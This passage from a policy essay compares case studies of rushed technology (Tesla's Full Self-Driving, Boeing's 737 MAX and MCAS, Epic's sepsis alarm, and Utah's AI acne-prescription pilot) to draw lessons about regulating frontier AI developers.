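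That is a large award for one crash, but Tesla could afford it. The company said in early 2023 that about 400,000 customers in the United States and Canada had bought Full Self-Driving. If they paid an average of $6,000 (an assumption, since the price changed often and reached $15,000), Tesla took in $2.4 billion, about ten times the award. It also collected driving data from its customers' cars, and by the end of 2024 investors valued it at more than $1 trillion. Tesla has settled other lawsuits for undisclosed sums, so its full legal costs are unknown, but nothing suggests they come close to its gains.

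Selling early made Tesla a great deal of money but did not give it a lead in the harder technology of driverless taxis. It started carrying paying passengers in Austin only in June 2025, five years after Waymo's public launch, and with employees on board. In October 2026, its Austin service still stopped at 11 p.m., which Musk said was to avoid running over pets in the dark. Federal investigators opened an inquiry into Tesla's new Cybercab one day after its launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

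### The Boeing 737 MAX

Tesla could sell its software without prior approval. Boeing needed a certificate for every new model of airliner, but regulators still certified a faulty one.

In December 2010, Boeing's European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but in the summer of 2011, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, prepared to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing quickly decided to put new engines on its 737, a 1960s design, instead of developing one from scratch, which would have taken years longer. It called the result the 737 MAX.

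The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. This tended to make the nose rise in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare, high-speed conditions, then extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The company assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and react within about four seconds. A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

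Airlines also wanted to save on training by having their existing 737 pilots fly the MAX without expensive simulator sessions. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required the sessions, which gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as a minor change. Boeing persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and many pilots prepared for the new model with a short course on a tablet computer.

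A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA estimated afterwards that, without a fix, the worldwide fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor had set off MCAS.

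Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States. The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. In January 2021, the company also agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Most of that money went to airlines, and $500 million to the victims' families. The discount on Southwest's first order of 150 aircraft would have come to $150 million, less than 1% of the cost of the grounding.

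The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing's own employees, who were supposed to act on its behalf. Regulators do this because the manufacturer has more engineers and knows the aircraft better. But the FAA delegated its review of MCAS without fully understanding how powerful the software had become, because Boeing had not properly explained the change. In a 2016 internal survey, about four in ten of the Boeing employees who did this work reported undue pressure.

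This is a warning for Amodei's plan to test AI models as the FAA tests aircraft. Unlike Boeing's delegates, METR's staff at Anthropic are not employed by the company they assess, but they too depend on it to tell them what has changed.

Boeing's rush to match Airbus was not obviously a mistake. Airbus had also put new engines on an old design, and its aircraft had no comparable disaster. Boeing sold thousands of MAXs, and it might have lost those sales if it had taken the time to develop a new aircraft. Airlines kept ordering the MAX after the grounding, partly because only Airbus offered a real alternative. The fatal shortcuts were much smaller decisions. Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing made MCAS compare both sensors and limited how often it could act, and the FAA required simulator training. Boeing could have taken all of these steps at the start.

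### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Some medical AI has reached patients without the slow approval process that medicine is known for. Epic, the largest supplier of electronic records to American hospitals, offered them a program to predict sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within days. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had tested it, but few outsiders had, partly because Epic kept the details secret.

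In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan compared the predictions of Epic's sepsis alarm with the records of 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The alarm identified 843 of these cases and missed 1,709. It went off in 6,971 stays, so about seven out of eight alarms were false. When one patient with sepsis was compared with one without, the program gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%, and guessing would achieve 50%.

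The study didn't show that the program had harmed anyone, since nurses and doctors also watch for sepsis. But false alarms take up their time and can lead them to ignore real ones. Epic disputed the findings, arguing that hospitals could adjust the alarm to suit their patients. In 2022, it released a redesigned version and recommended that hospitals train it on their own records before using it. The Food and Drug Administration also made clear that year that it regarded such software as a medical device.

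Epic lost little by being early. A hospital that disliked the alarm could turn it off, but replacing the records system would have taken years and been very expensive, so the alarm's accuracy had little effect on whether the hospital remained a customer. This weakens the argument that hospitals will reward the most reliable product, because they often buy AI as part of a larger system.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

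Utah is trying a more gradual approach. On October 5, 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI examines photographs of a patient's face, reads their medical history and prescribes acne treatment. The AI can choose from only eight creams and gels, and treats only adults with mild to moderate acne. Oversight loosens in stages, which HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) sets out:

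| Patients | What a physician checks |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, in a weekly review afterwards |
| All later ones | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

Nolla must also report any harm to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

The stages are short. By the formula for failure-free trials, 100 prescriptions without a serious error would show only that the rate of such errors is probably below 3%, and 500 would lower that limit to 0.6%. That evidence would be far too weak for a heart drug, but the most likely side effects of these acne treatments are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had also tested the system on more than 10,000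 cases beforehand. Nolla reports that its AI agreed with doctors more than 96% of the time in internal tests.

In an earlier pilot, Utah allowed another company, Doctronic, to renew existing prescriptions with AI. The medical licensing board protested that nobody had consulted it. The state kept the programme but removed two drugs from the list. Nolla met the board before getting permission, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews. Despite this extra step, Nolla became the first company whose AI writes new prescriptions in the United States.

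It is too early to call the pilot a success, since Nolla had been treating patients for only two months by early December. The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, doubts that AI can meet the standard required of a doctor. Utah has only suspended a rule, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* stresses that the state has not certified the technology. But Utah can stop the experiment while few people are exposed to it, which was no longer possible with Epic's sepsis program once hospitals across the country were using it.

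### How much these cases prove

These cases are all well known because of how they turned out, so they are a poor sample. A company that cut corners and got away with it rarely attracts an investigation. Uber, for example, opened its ordinary taxi service in many cities before the law clearly allowed it, and became the market leader. Careful companies can also fail without anyone blaming their caution. Ford closed its driverless-car company, Argo AI, in 2022, although Argo had never had a crash like Cruise's.

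The companies also differed in much more than speed. Waymo had more money and experience than Cruise, and perhaps better technology. Hill and Stein could allow for differences like these because they had thousands of protein structures to compare, but nobody can do that with two taxi companies. The cases show that haste can destroy the prize a company is racing for, but not how often it does.

These cases also show more about regulators than about customers. Regulators responded to haste in every case, but with very different severity. Cruise and Boeing needed official permission to operate, and they lost billions of dollars when it was withdrawn. Tesla and Epic could sell without prior approval. They faced recalls, lawsuits or new guidance afterwards, and kept most of their gains. If California had only been able to fine Cruise $500,000, the company's cars might have been back on the road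 within weeks.

Most frontier developers are closer to Tesla than to Boeing, because they can release a general-purpose model in the United States without a certificate. They therefore can't assume that haste will hurt them as much as it hurt Cruise. The public is also less protected than airline passengers were after the second MAX crash. Regulators could ground every remaining MAX, but they couldn't withdraw an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.
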